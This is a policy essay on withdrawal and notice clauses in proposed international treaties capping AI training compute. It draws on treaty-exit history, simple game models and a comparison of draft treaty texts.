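States rarely leave treaties, though they do so more often than lawyers used to assume. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of the 5,416 treaties on record (3.5%). Adjusted for the growing number of commitments, the rate of withdrawal stayed level or fell slightly over the decades. Many withdrawals were not hostile, since states often leave an old treaty to join its replacement.

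These figures make it hard to argue that an exit right usually destroys a treaty. They are weaker evidence on whether it weakens a treaty while everyone remains. Helfer warns that members who fear a partner will leave have less reason to invest in complying. A count of withdrawals would miss that effect, and it also leaves out members that got what they wanted by threatening to leave.

Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep states in an agreement, either. In the late 1940s and 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization and three Eastern European states left UNESCO, although neither organisation's founding treaty then provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation.

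When a change of government prompts a withdrawal, delaying exit can be more effective than banning it. As Huikuri and Shim recount, President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. No member could give notice in the first three years, and notice then took another year to take effect. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and stayed out for 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, only the one-year period applied, and the United States was out by January 2026.

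A similar delay in a compute cap agreement would stop a newly elected president who disliked the cap from withdrawing quickly. It would also delay a government that had good reason to fear a non-member. The drafters could set a long delay for ordinary withdrawals and a short one for withdrawals over a non-member's advance, but this would work only if they could stop governments from using such an advance as a pretext.

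A duty to give reasons may not be enough to stop governments from abusing an escape clause. Some human-rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency if they notify the other members. Helfer describes two studies of these suspensions. Democracies with strong courts were among the most likely to use them, and they generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Autocracies committed more violations during emergencies, including of rights that the treaties never allow anyone to suspend. The procedure worked best on governments that already answered to judges and voters at home.

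### From tariffs to security

A trade escape does limited damage because a government can lower a tariff again. In the trade model, the other side loses a year's benefit and then the old arrangement resumes. AI models trained while a compute cap was suspended would still exist after the cap returned, so even a temporary escape could permanently change the balance between members. Other members would therefore have much less reason to tolerate an escape in the hope of using the same right later.

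This may be why arms-control treaties rarely allow temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner noticed that the ABM and INF treaties and most of the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no such clause, although some allowed withdrawal. They attribute this to weaker domestic pressure on arms control than on trade. The time available to respond may also matter. Under the naval treaties of the 1930s, members could let each other exceed the limits partly because a battleship took years to build, so everyone would have a chance to respond. This suggests that an AI agreement should allow temporary suspension only where members could see and match each other's response before anyone gained a lasting lead.

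Security treaties also depend more heavily on particular members. The trade and environmental studies estimate how clauses affect an average state, and small states make up most of their data. In an AI agreement, the decisions of the United States and China would matter most, and if either left, the others could lose their reason to stay. Even a reliable estimate of the average effect on joining would be little help in predicting how those two governments would respond.

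Officials' private statements are better evidence of how a great power decides whether to accept an arms limit. American officials wanted an escape clause before they would join either the 1936 naval treaty or the 1963 test ban. Neither case shows how generous the clause had to be, and in 1963 they accepted a vaguer one than they had asked for.

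## When does one member's exit bring down the limits for all?

If the United States left a compute cap, China would have little reason to keep it, and vice versa. Each would therefore watch the other as closely as it watched any non-member. Critics of escape clauses fear that each government might leave only because it expected the other to, ending an agreement both still wanted.

### Two members who watch each other

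A two-member game with illustrative payoffs shows when that fear is justified. Each member decides whether to stay or leave without knowing the other's choice. If both stay, each gets 4. If both leave and race, each gets 2. If only one leaves, it gets 3 and the other, still holding back, gets 0.

A member does best by staying if the other stays (4 against 3) and by leaving if the other leaves (2 against 0). If it thinks the other will stay with probability p, staying is worth 4p on average and leaving is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so staying is better only if p is above 2/3. Two governments that each put the chance at 60% would both leave and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

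When a non-member makes progress, joint restraint protects the members less. If its value to each member falls to 3.5, the required trust rises to 80%. Two governments that trusted each other at 75% would have stayed before but will now leave, even though staying together is still worth much more to them than racing. If the value falls to 3, a member gains nothing by staying even when it is certain the other will stay. A non-member can therefore end the agreement without overtaking anyone, by advancing far enough for the members' doubts about each other to matter.

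An escape clause changes the other payoffs. If the clause adds a notice period to the first version, the abandoned member has time to react and gets 1 instead of 0, so the required trust falls to 50%. But the clause also makes leaving lawful, so a member loses less by leaving. If the lone leaver gets 3.5 instead of 3, the required trust rises back to 2/3.

| Version of the game | Both stay | Leaves alone | Abandoned | Both leave | Trust needed |
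|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Non-member advances | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Non-member advances further | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | None is enough |
| No advance, with notice | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| No advance, with notice and cheaper exit | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

So the same clause makes the agreement both safer and more fragile, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. With other numbers, either effect could be larger. The abandoned member's payoff depends on how far the leaver can get before anyone responds, which depends on the notice period, the quality of monitoring and the hardware the abandoned member has available. The lone leaver's payoff depends on the value of its head start and on what the others do to it afterwards. The value of a joint exit depends mostly on how dangerous the race would be.

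A notice period probably also shortens the leaver's head start. If that lowered the leaver's payoff from 3.5 back to 3, the required trust would return to 50%. Negotiators who worried only about each other would want long notice and heavy penalties for leaving, and some AI treaty drafts do include penalties. But long notice also keeps both members bound by the limits while a non-member advances.

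The more members a treaty has, the less the loss of one matters, up to a point. In the earlier example of ten states, a treaty among all ten could lose six members before restraint stopped being worthwhile for the rest. The effect also depends on which member leaves, because real members are unequal. If the United States left, the cap would lose most of what it restrained, but the exit of a state with a few hundred chips would make almost no difference.

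### How often one exit leads to others

When one state leaves an international organisation, the others usually stay. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, typically over one state's quarrel with one organisation. A powerful state's departure, however, makes further exits more likely. Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been copying Britain or may already have shared its low opinion of UNIDO.

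The United States left UNIDO in 1996, and the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut its staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) use this case in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* to explain why organisations often outlive the loss of an important member. Across 532 organisations, they found no clear link between withdrawals and an organisation's death, even when several members left.

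A founding member's exit, by contrast, was associated with about five times the risk that the organisation would die in the following year, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 times to almost 20. This would matter for an AI agreement founded by the United States and China. But a founder sometimes leaves because the organisation is already failing. The International Tin Council, which tried to hold up the price of tin, lost two founders in 1982, when the United States and Brazil did not sign its new treaty. By 1985 new technology and heavy supply from non-members had pushed prices down beyond the council's control, and it closed in 1990. It might have failed even if both founders had stayed.

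The study also found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. That estimate is hard to take literally, because it puts the risk of death in the following year at practically zero. Probably no organisation in the data died that soon. The plain count is more useful. Of 51 organisations that a powerful member left, 44 survived and five died.

Survival is a weak test of a treaty meant to limit something, because the organisation can outlast the limits. In this study, an organisation counts as dead when it has fewer than three members, holds no full meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat. By that standard, the League of Nations survived until April 1946, when it had 23 members, down from a peak of 58. But Germany had left the League and its disarmament conference in October 1933, and the attempt to limit armaments collapsed soon afterwards.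 A compute cap could also collapse while its secretariat continued to hold meetings.

### What leaving costs the state that leaves

Exits appear to cluster more in treaties than in organisations. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) found 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations while others remained bound. Of these, 222 were the first exit from a treaty and 350 followed an earlier exit, though some of the later exits may have been unrelated to the earlier ones.

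Schmidt mainly asked how other states treat the leaver. For each first exit, Schmidt compared how often the treaty's remaining members and similar states outside it ratified treaties to which the leaver already belonged, before and after the exit. The remaining members ratified such treaties 7.9% less often over the next seven years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, Schmidt estimates the loss at 29 ratifications out of an expected 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. This suggests that a state that leaves loses goodwill among the remaining members but does not get a general reputation for unreliability.

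The penalty was larger when the exit got more public attention. After withdrawals from security and economic treaties, it also spread to other subjects. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the estimate is weak evidence about arms control alone. A loss of 8% is small compared with what a government might expect to gain from a lead in AI. In the game, the penalty would slightly lower the lone leaver's payoff. A clause that makes leaving lawful does not remove the penalty, since nearly all the exits in the data followed the treaty's rules on notice.

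Other members also learn from watching an exit. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Britain's departure from the European Union was so long and costly that it strengthened support for integration elsewhere in the Union. Members of the landmine treaty may have learned instead that leaving is easy, since the five governments that left faced little more than criticism.

Notice periods have stopped some expected waves of exits. In 2016 Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, and African leaders discussed a mass withdrawal. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) records that only Burundi left. A South African court ruled that the government could not give notice without parliament's approval, the Gambia got a new president, and both countries cancelled their notices before the one-year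 notice period ended. International law lets a state cancel its notice at any time before its withdrawal takes effect. The game omits this possibility, because its players choose once and cannot return.

About half of the states that leave an organisation later rejoin it. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and rejoined in 1980, though Helfer cites its notice of withdrawal as a threat that won reforms before it took effect. Rejoining a compute cap would undo less of the effect of leaving, because the models trained outside the cap would remain.

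### Shared shocks and the whalers of 1959

Most of this evidence concerns states with grievances of their own. A non-member's advance in AI would alarm all the members at once, so several might leave together even if none was reacting to another's exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find similar clusters of withdrawals just before and during the Second World War, and from 1949 to 1952, when the Soviet bloc left many global bodies.

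A third cluster of exits followed the Iranian revolution of 1979, when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left the Central Treaty Organization, an anti-Soviet alliance that never had more than five full members. The alliance had survived Iraq's exit twenty years earlier, but these departures ended it. The 2024 study excludes the alliance from its statistics because, in so small a group, losing members is nearly the same as dissolving. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it omits a case that resembles an AI agreement between a few great powers more closely than a UN agency does.

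The International Whaling Commission is a better guide than most organisations because its main job was setting limits. In 1959 several whaling states threatened to leave over their quotas. The commission changed its policies, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats. The Netherlands left anyway and returned in 1962. While it was out, the commission went two seasons without an overall limit on the Antarctic catch. Members had loosened the limits for everyone to keep or win back a few states.

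When the commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, Canada left. Iceland followed ten years later, and Japan announced its exit in 2018, but this time the ban stayed in place. In 1959 the members had been competing for the same whales, so a fleet that held back would have left more for the Dutch. By the time of the later exits, most members had no whaling industry and another state's catch took nothing from them, so being abandoned, in the terms of the game, did them much less harm.

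An AI agreement would contain both kinds of member. The United States and China would relate to each other as the whaling states did in 1959. A country with no AI laboratories that joined because it feared an uncontrollable system would be more like the later opponents of whaling. It could keep its own limits no matter who left, but its restraint would not slow the AI race.

### Staying ready to test bombs

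A member that is unsure of the others can also stay in the agreement while keeping the means to leave it. The United States learned the value of this in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. The United States had suspended its own tests in 1958 and then dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Its return to testing was slow and "economically very costly", according to a history by William Ogle, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Its first new series of atmospheric tests did not start until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests while its diplomats were still negotiating.

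Kennedy's 1963 promise to stay ready to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere became a standing programme. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) gives the programme's purpose as being able to "institute promptly" such tests if the Soviet Union, another member, abrogated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The directive does not give China, a non-member, as a reason, although China had been testing in the atmosphere since 1964.

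By 1965 the United States could have started a series of tests two months after an order. Maintaining this readiness required a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, a stock of rockets for sampling radioactive clouds, regular joint exercises and three aircraft equipped as flying laboratories. The scientists practiced partly by flying the aircraft during solar eclipses.

Readiness was hard to maintain while it went unused. In October 1969, the government accepted a slower response as it faced budget pressure and its technical aims changed. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the new plan to allow five to six months before the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months before high-altitude tests of a missile-defence warhead. The Commission cut contractor support by about half, ended the joint exercises and got rid of vehicles and construction equipment. It lent most of the buildings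 at one Hawaiian site to other agencies, including the Post Office, but kept the right to take them back.

The flying laboratories lost most of their funding in the mid-1970s. Officials still told Congress that the aim was "a prompt capability to resume nuclear testing", as quoted in *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976) in the New Zealand student newspaper Salient. Johnston Atoll stayed in reserve for renewed testing until Congress stopped funding that mission in 1993.

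The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, but American readiness was probably not the reason. The Soviet government stayed in the treaty even after 1969, when the American response time at least doubled, which should have made leaving more attractive if readiness had been the deterrent. Both countries could learn most of what they wanted from underground tests. The readiness programme might have made more difference if the treaty had failed, because a two-month response would have avoided about six of the eight months that the United States lost in 1961 and 1962.

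### Idle chips, empty halls and stored weights

A member could stay ready to resume training by using its chips to serve customers until the day it left the agreement, and then reassigning them. A cap on training lets companies keep running existing models, and many of the chips that do this work can also train. A stock of idle chips, the AI equivalent of Johnston Atoll, would cost more. If $800 million of chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, stayed useful for five years, a member would lose $160 million a year by leaving them in storage. Unlike the test programme, a reserve of working chips would pay for itself, so budget cuts would not shrink it.

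To slow such a switch, members could restrict how they connect their chips, because only training needs fast links among thousands of chips. If members kept their clusters small, a member that left would have to rebuild its data centres before switching, and the others might notice.

Unfinished data centres would be a slower reserve. A hall with power and cooling but no chips could save a member much of the construction time, and other members could see it by satellite. A laboratory that stopped a training run when the cap took effect could also store the half-trained model's weights on a few drives and resume training years later. Storage would cost almost nothing, but other members could not check for the weights, so this reserve could not discourage anyone from leaving.

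Readiness deters other members only if they can see it, but seeing it may also frighten them. A member that sees a rival's empty data halls cannot tell whether the rival is guarding against a betrayal or planning one of its own, as the Soviet Union was during the nuclear test-ban talks. The reserves would also be very unequal because the United States has far more chips than China, so they would reassure the American government about a Chinese exit but make China more afraid of an American one.

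The game gives a rough idea of what a hedge has to achieve. If both members keep reserves that raise the abandoned member's payoff from 0 to 1, the required trust falls from 67% to 50%, just as it does with notice. But if holding those reserves unused lowers each member's payoff by 0.5 for as long as both stay, joint restraint is worth only 3.5, and the required trust is back at 67%. The reserves therefore help only if holding them lowers payoffs by less than 0.5, which favours chips that do useful work while they are held.

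Reserves also change what happens after a breakdown. Members with chips, data halls and half-trained models would catch up with a leaver sooner, so nobody would be far behind for long. But all members would also reach dangerous models sooner. If that reduced the value of a race to each member from 2 to 1, with the other payoffs as they were at the start, the required trust would again fall to 50%, because both members would have more reason to avoid a race. However, an unintended breakdown, such as one set off by a false alarm about a non-member, would then leave each member worse off by 3 instead of 2.

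## What do AI treaty drafts say about leaving, and would it work?

A member with working chips and half-trained models could leave an agreement that caps compute and resume training within weeks. AI treaty drafts disagree about whether to allow this. Miotti would let the member leave after six months with all its hardware, while Scher and colleagues would take the hardware away first. Finke wants members to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead of a non-member.

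### The exit terms compared

Both full treaty texts copy the 1963 supreme-interests clause. Miotti's draft keeps the NPT's requirement that a departing state describe the extraordinary events, but the statement goes to the UN Secretary-General instead of the Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. The state must obey the ordinary limits until then and has no obligations to the other members afterwards.

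Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that wants to leave only has to give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections. It doesn't have to give reasons, which is odd in such a strict draft. If a member were leaving because of a non-member's project, the others would learn from its reasons what they needed to stop to keep it in the agreement.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy AI above the limits after it leaves. It must either permanently disable all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or send them abroad, into custody that the agreement's Executive Council approves. Any cluster of more than sixteen H100s is covered, so this would include practically every data centre that runs AI services.

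The remaining members would also keep the right to act against a state that leaves. Article XII allows "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. These actions would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

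An earlier version of the exit terms, *Article XV* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave an international agency sole responsibility for disarming a departing member. The later draft shares that responsibility with the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which makes the rule easier to enforce against a small state. But the council decides by unanimous consensus, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, so if the United States were leaving, it could apparently veto decisions about where its own chips went.

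*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty under which members would pause work on a model if government AI safety institutes found that it posed an unacceptable risk. The condition does not depend on what non-members do. The proposal's provisions do not mention withdrawal, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, including a presumption against leaving and a 12-month notice period.

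Members of this treaty might feel less need to leave, because they could keep training larger models as long as the institutes accepted the risk. A non-member's advance would put pressure on the institutes instead. They might approve models they would have stopped a year earlier, and the limits would loosen without any member giving notice of withdrawal.

| Draft | Notice | Reasons | Before leaving | Afterwards |
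|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, for comparison | 3 months | Required | Nothing extra | Nothing specified |
| Miotti | 6 months | Required | Nothing extra | Nothing specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Not required | Give up or disable covered chips | Sanctions or force if it pursues superintelligence |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
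| Finke (recommendation only) | 4 months | Extraordinary events | Nothing extra | Left open |

None of these terms has been negotiated. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant as an illustration, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law.

### Would a state disarm before leaving?

Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. In a separate post on non-members, MIRI adds that a country that leaves is more dangerous than one that never joined, since members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware. Disarming a country that leaves is also supposed to protect it, because others have less reason to attack a country that visibly cannot build superintelligence.

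Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT. The nearest precedents are the French and German proposals of the 2000s to limit what a state leaving the NPT could keep or do, but governments never made them binding.

A supreme-interests clause lets a state leave a treaty because it is in danger, but this draft's disarmament rule defeats that purpose. A member alarmed by a non-member's new data centre would have to dismantle its own while the non-member finished building. No government would use the clause on those terms. The draft therefore gives almost no exit right to a state that wants to keep using AI, even though its withdrawal clause is worded almost identically to one that governments have accepted for sixty years.

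A member that wanted out would probably do better to break the treaty than to withdraw lawfully. It would face sanctions and perhaps force for resuming training either way, but if it broke the treaty it would still have its chips. A small state that imports its hardware might still comply, because it could not withstand sanctions or force. But no coalition could confiscate American chips against the U.S. government's will without risking a major war.

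A great power might not sign such terms in the first place. In 1936 and 1963, the American government wanted a usable way out of a treaty before it would join. A president would now have to ask the Senate to approve a treaty that the country could leave only after shipping away or destroying most of its data centres.

MIRI answers that governments would consider this agreement only if they were already very worried about superintelligence, and that they might then care more about making exit hard for their rivals than about keeping it easy for themselves. Under Article I of *If Anyone Builds It*, only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state that refused to join would therefore also give up supervised chips without gaining the freedom to use unsupervised ones. This argument is good for countries that depend on imported chips,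 but much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and for China, which is trying to build its own supply chain.

A milder rule, like the French proposal for the NPT, would require a departing state to return only the chips it had bought because of its membership. Importers would find that easier to accept, but it would not cover the two members whose exit would matter most.

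### Chips that need other members' approval

Scher and colleagues mention three technical ways to make leaving harder, though their draft includes none of them. All three reduce the need for the leaver's cooperation.

American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in their large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. This would be the quickest remedy against a country that left the agreement, but either side could also use it as a weapon. In a crisis over Taiwan, each might fear that the other was about to destroy its AI industry and be tempted to act first. A hacker who got control of the switch could do the same damage.

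A licensing system would be less drastic. New chips would contain a hardware lock that stopped them working unless several members kept renewing their approval. If a state left, the others could let its licences lapse and restore them if it returned. But locked chips would take years to replace those already in use, and a state that could make its own chips could leave out the lock. Every member would also depend on its rivals to keep any AI used in its hospitals and banks running.

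Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. The host would have a lot of leverage over the owner, and it would need to be strong enough to refuse a superpower that wanted its data centres back.

Licences have one advantage over automatic disarmament when a non-member is the threat. If the other members agreed that the non-member was dangerous, they could keep approving the leaver's chips, but they could refuse a state that was using the non-member as an excuse. The leaver would have to trust them to recognise the danger it saw. Finke mentions an arrangement in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and calls it the more favourable case, but assumes it will not exist when the agreement starts.

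Penalties are the non-technical alternative. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks any AI treaty will be vulnerable because a state might gain so much by defecting, and proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gain. If a defector gained an overwhelming advantage, the other states might be unable to punish it. Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence could treat the agreement as an indication of how to remedy the defection, but relying on a system built in breach of a treaty to do this would be optimistic. A state that withdrew with proper notice would also deny that it had defected.

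### Where Finke's four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a non-member that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts constructing buildings to house them. When it finishes, it will be roughly level with the leading members. Finke wants the notice period to be short enough for the members to stay ahead.

The limit in this scenario is much higher than 10²⁴ FLOP. Finke assumes it is roughly the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so the non-member needs a very large site. Finke uses the shorter of two record construction times (about four months for a completed facility, compared with 12 for a planned gigawatt-scale site) so that a member's notice would run out just as the fastest builder was ready to start training.

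Finke states two assumptions behind the four-month notice period: members have no reliable way to prevent or predict a non-member's growth in computing power, and construction does not get faster. A longer period would be safe if members could see a chip purchase coming a year ahead, but four months would be too long if builders learned to finish in two.

A four-month notice period is fairly short for treaties in general. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined. But it is not short for arms control. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Finke's appendix mistakenly gives the NPT's period as six months, which makes four months look short by comparison, but the error does not affect Finke's calculation, which depends only on construction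 times.

The calculation does not apply to a much lower cap. The 770 or so H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would fit in an existing data centre. A non-member that already had the chips would need almost no construction time, so even a four-month notice period would be far too long for a member that wanted to exceed the cap first. But the non-member's model would be much weaker than those that members had trained before the cap, so members would have less reason to hurry.

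Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause for historical reasons if no non-member could realistically catch up. Finke considers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 a relative success and points to the controversy over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. In Finke's comparison of ways to relax or end an agreement, withdrawal over extraordinary events rates low on accuracy and verifiability and high only on preserving sovereignty.

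The naval example does not quite support leaving out an exit right. By Finke's account, any party to the 1922 treaty could end it for everyone, without giving a reason, on two years' notice once a fixed term of about 14 years was over. Japan gave notice in 1934. The treaty lacked only an early exit. Finke's proposed agreement is similar, since it would last five years and then need the members' consent to continue. Without a withdrawal clause, an unhappy member would have to wait five years at most. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no time limit, so without a withdrawal clause it would bind an unhappy member indefinitely.

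Negotiators would also have to judge before signing how likely non-members were to advance, and that likelihood could change within a year or two. Adding an exit right later would require amending the treaty, and a member that benefited from the others' restraint could refuse. It would be safer to include the right from the start but let members use it only if a non-member acquired a stated number of chips.

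### Who would finish first

A timeline shows how much the notice period matters. Suppose a non-member takes four months to build a data centre and three to train a model, so it finishes at month 7. A member detects the construction at month 2 and gives notice at month 3. The member already has a data centre ready and also needs three months to train a model.

| Notice period | Free to train | Finishes training | Behind the non-member |
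|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (NPT) | Month 6 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| 4 months (Finke) | Month 7 | Month 10 | 3 months |
| 6 months (Miotti) | Month 9 | Month 12 | 5 months |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | Month 15 | Month 18 | 11 months |

The member loses under every rule. Finke's four-month notice period would produce a tie if the member gave notice on the day construction began, because both states would then start training at month 4. That would leave no time to detect the project or argue about it, and each month spent on either would put the member a month behind. After giving notice at month 3, the member could tie only if the notice period were one month.

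Preparing during the notice period helps only up to a point. If the member had no data centre ready and needed four months to prepare one, it could do most or all of that work while it waited, and would finish at month 10 under either three or four months' notice. If the treaty banned preparation until the member had left, it would finish at month 13 under three months' notice and month 14 under four. No amount of preparation would let it finish first under four months' notice, because it could not start training until the month the non-member finished.

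An estimate of month 18 is far too optimistic under Scher and colleagues' draft, because the departing state would spend months 3 to 15 giving up its chips. It would then have to replace them while the members controlled most of the chip supply.

An existing lead changes the result much more. Suppose the non-member's new model is still six months behind the best one the member trained before the cap. The non-member would catch up at month 13. The member would stay ahead if it finished at month 9, 10 or 12, but with 12 months' notice it would finish five months too late. The last column of the table therefore also gives the lead a member needs. The average American lead over China, about seven months, would be enough for every notice period except the longest.

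Whether members keep such a lead depends on whether the treaty lets them keep their existing models. Scher and colleagues' draft would let members continue running them. Miotti's draft would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, so members would have to give up their best models when the treaty took effect and would have no lead to protect them during the six months' notice.

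A lead also shrinks while the cap is in force. If a follower two years behind kept up its pace while the members stood still, it would be only 11 months behind after 13 months, and 12 months' notice would be too long from then on. Four months' notice would be short enough for another eight months. Drafters could therefore start with a long notice period and shorten it at each review conference as outsiders caught up.

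A long notice period also encourages members to give notice early. To finish at the same time as the non-member under a 12-month rule, the member would have to give notice eight months before construction began, based on little more than suspicion. It could cancel the notice if nothing happened, as international law allows, but the other members might have started their own preparations by then. Scher and colleagues' draft would discourage such precautionary notices, because giving notice starts the disarmament.

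### Match the non-member or stop it

This planning is worthwhile only if catching up makes a member safer. MIRI argues that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, because nobody knows how to control it. If so, a member that leaves to build its own superintelligence adds a second danger to the one it is worried about. Miotti (2026) similarly argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On this view, members should stay in the agreement and stop the non-member.

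*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal for a coalition that could start without the United States or China, relies on the same remedy. Members would respond to an outsider's dangerous research with export controls, then sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

The same proposal argues that whoever first automates all the main steps of AI research will gain a lead that can only grow, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear weapons never gave anyone such a lead, because the superpowers could deter each other. A government that accepts the proposal's argument might fear falling behind, and if it also expects the technology to be controllable, it will want to leave the agreement in time to compete.

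Finke agrees that the important risks endanger all of humanity but still wants a right to exit so that governments keep some freedom of action.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose any project to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the non-member has a 50% chance of dominating the member if it is the only one with a project, and a 10% chance if the member has matched it. Attempts to stop the non-member succeed 80% of the time.

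| The member's response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and do nothing | 10% | 45% |
| Leave and match | 19% | 8% |
| Stay and try to stop the non-member | 2% | 9% |

Matching is better than doing nothing unless the government thinks a catastrophe is at least four times as bad as domination. If each project had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to about 40 times, and most governments would probably leave. If the chance were 50%, leaving would be a mistake even for a government that thought the two outcomes equally bad. So much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape control, and experts differ widely on that.

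Trying to stop the non-member scores best in the table, which doesn't count the harm the attempt itself could do. If the government considered catastrophe, domination and war equally bad, a 16% chance of causing a war would cancel the option's advantage over matching. The risk might be much lower than 16% against a small state with one data centre, but it could easily be higher against a state that has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector.

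### Objections to stopping it

In the timeline, members have five months between detecting the project and the end of training. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. Sabotage or an air strike could work, preferably before the building is finished. After month 7, the non-member could copy the weights to a portable drive, so destroying the data centre would no longer remove the model.

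MIRI would prefer to stop non-members from getting chips well before that. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step of advanced chip production, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. But better algorithms could offset much of this disadvantage. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a non-member with only a fifth of its original chips left after five years could still do more than it could with all of them at the start. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through algorithms alone.

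Using force against a non-member would also be hard to justify legally. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, and Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Under the middle-powers proposal, members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. Members can adopt that rule among themselves, but a non-member could still call an air strike on its data centre an act of aggression, and many other governments would agree.

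A member frightened by a non-member also could not count on help, because Article XII permits protective actions but does not require them. According to MIRI's summary, members must only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders. If the others decided the non-member was harmless, the frightened member would have to act alone or leave. MIRI concedes that members with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and race if they are not certain they can stop an outsider.

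A mistaken attack would also do more harm than a mistaken withdrawal notice. A member can cancel its notice if the alarm proves false, but bombing a data center full of ordinary servers would kill people and might start a war.

### Objections to matching it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. Their argument concerns the United States, but it applies equally to a member that leaves an agreement because a non-member is advancing. That member would join a race in which both the non-member and its former partners might want to destroy its data centres.

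They also conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, so members who can inspect each other can achieve cooperation. Cooperation is less likely with a non-member that does not believe in the danger, or believes it can win before anyone reacts.

The winner-take-all argument also weakens the case for leaving late. If the first state to automate AI research gains a lead that only grows, a member that finishes two or three months later has taken the risks of a race and still lost. The notice periods in these drafts would usually put a member without an existing lead in that position, unless it left much sooner or stopped the non-member.

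Matching a non-member's advance makes the most sense when the advance falls well short of superintelligence, such as a model that is very good at cyberattacks but poses no risk of escaping control. Article XII would not justify force against such a project unless members had evidence that it was aimed at superintelligence, and the exit terms would disarm any member that left. The members' best option might be to raise the training limits. MIRI's draft lets the technical agency adjust these limits in an emergency for 30 days before the council has to approve the change. A three-month training run would outlast that period, so it would still need both American and Chinese consent.

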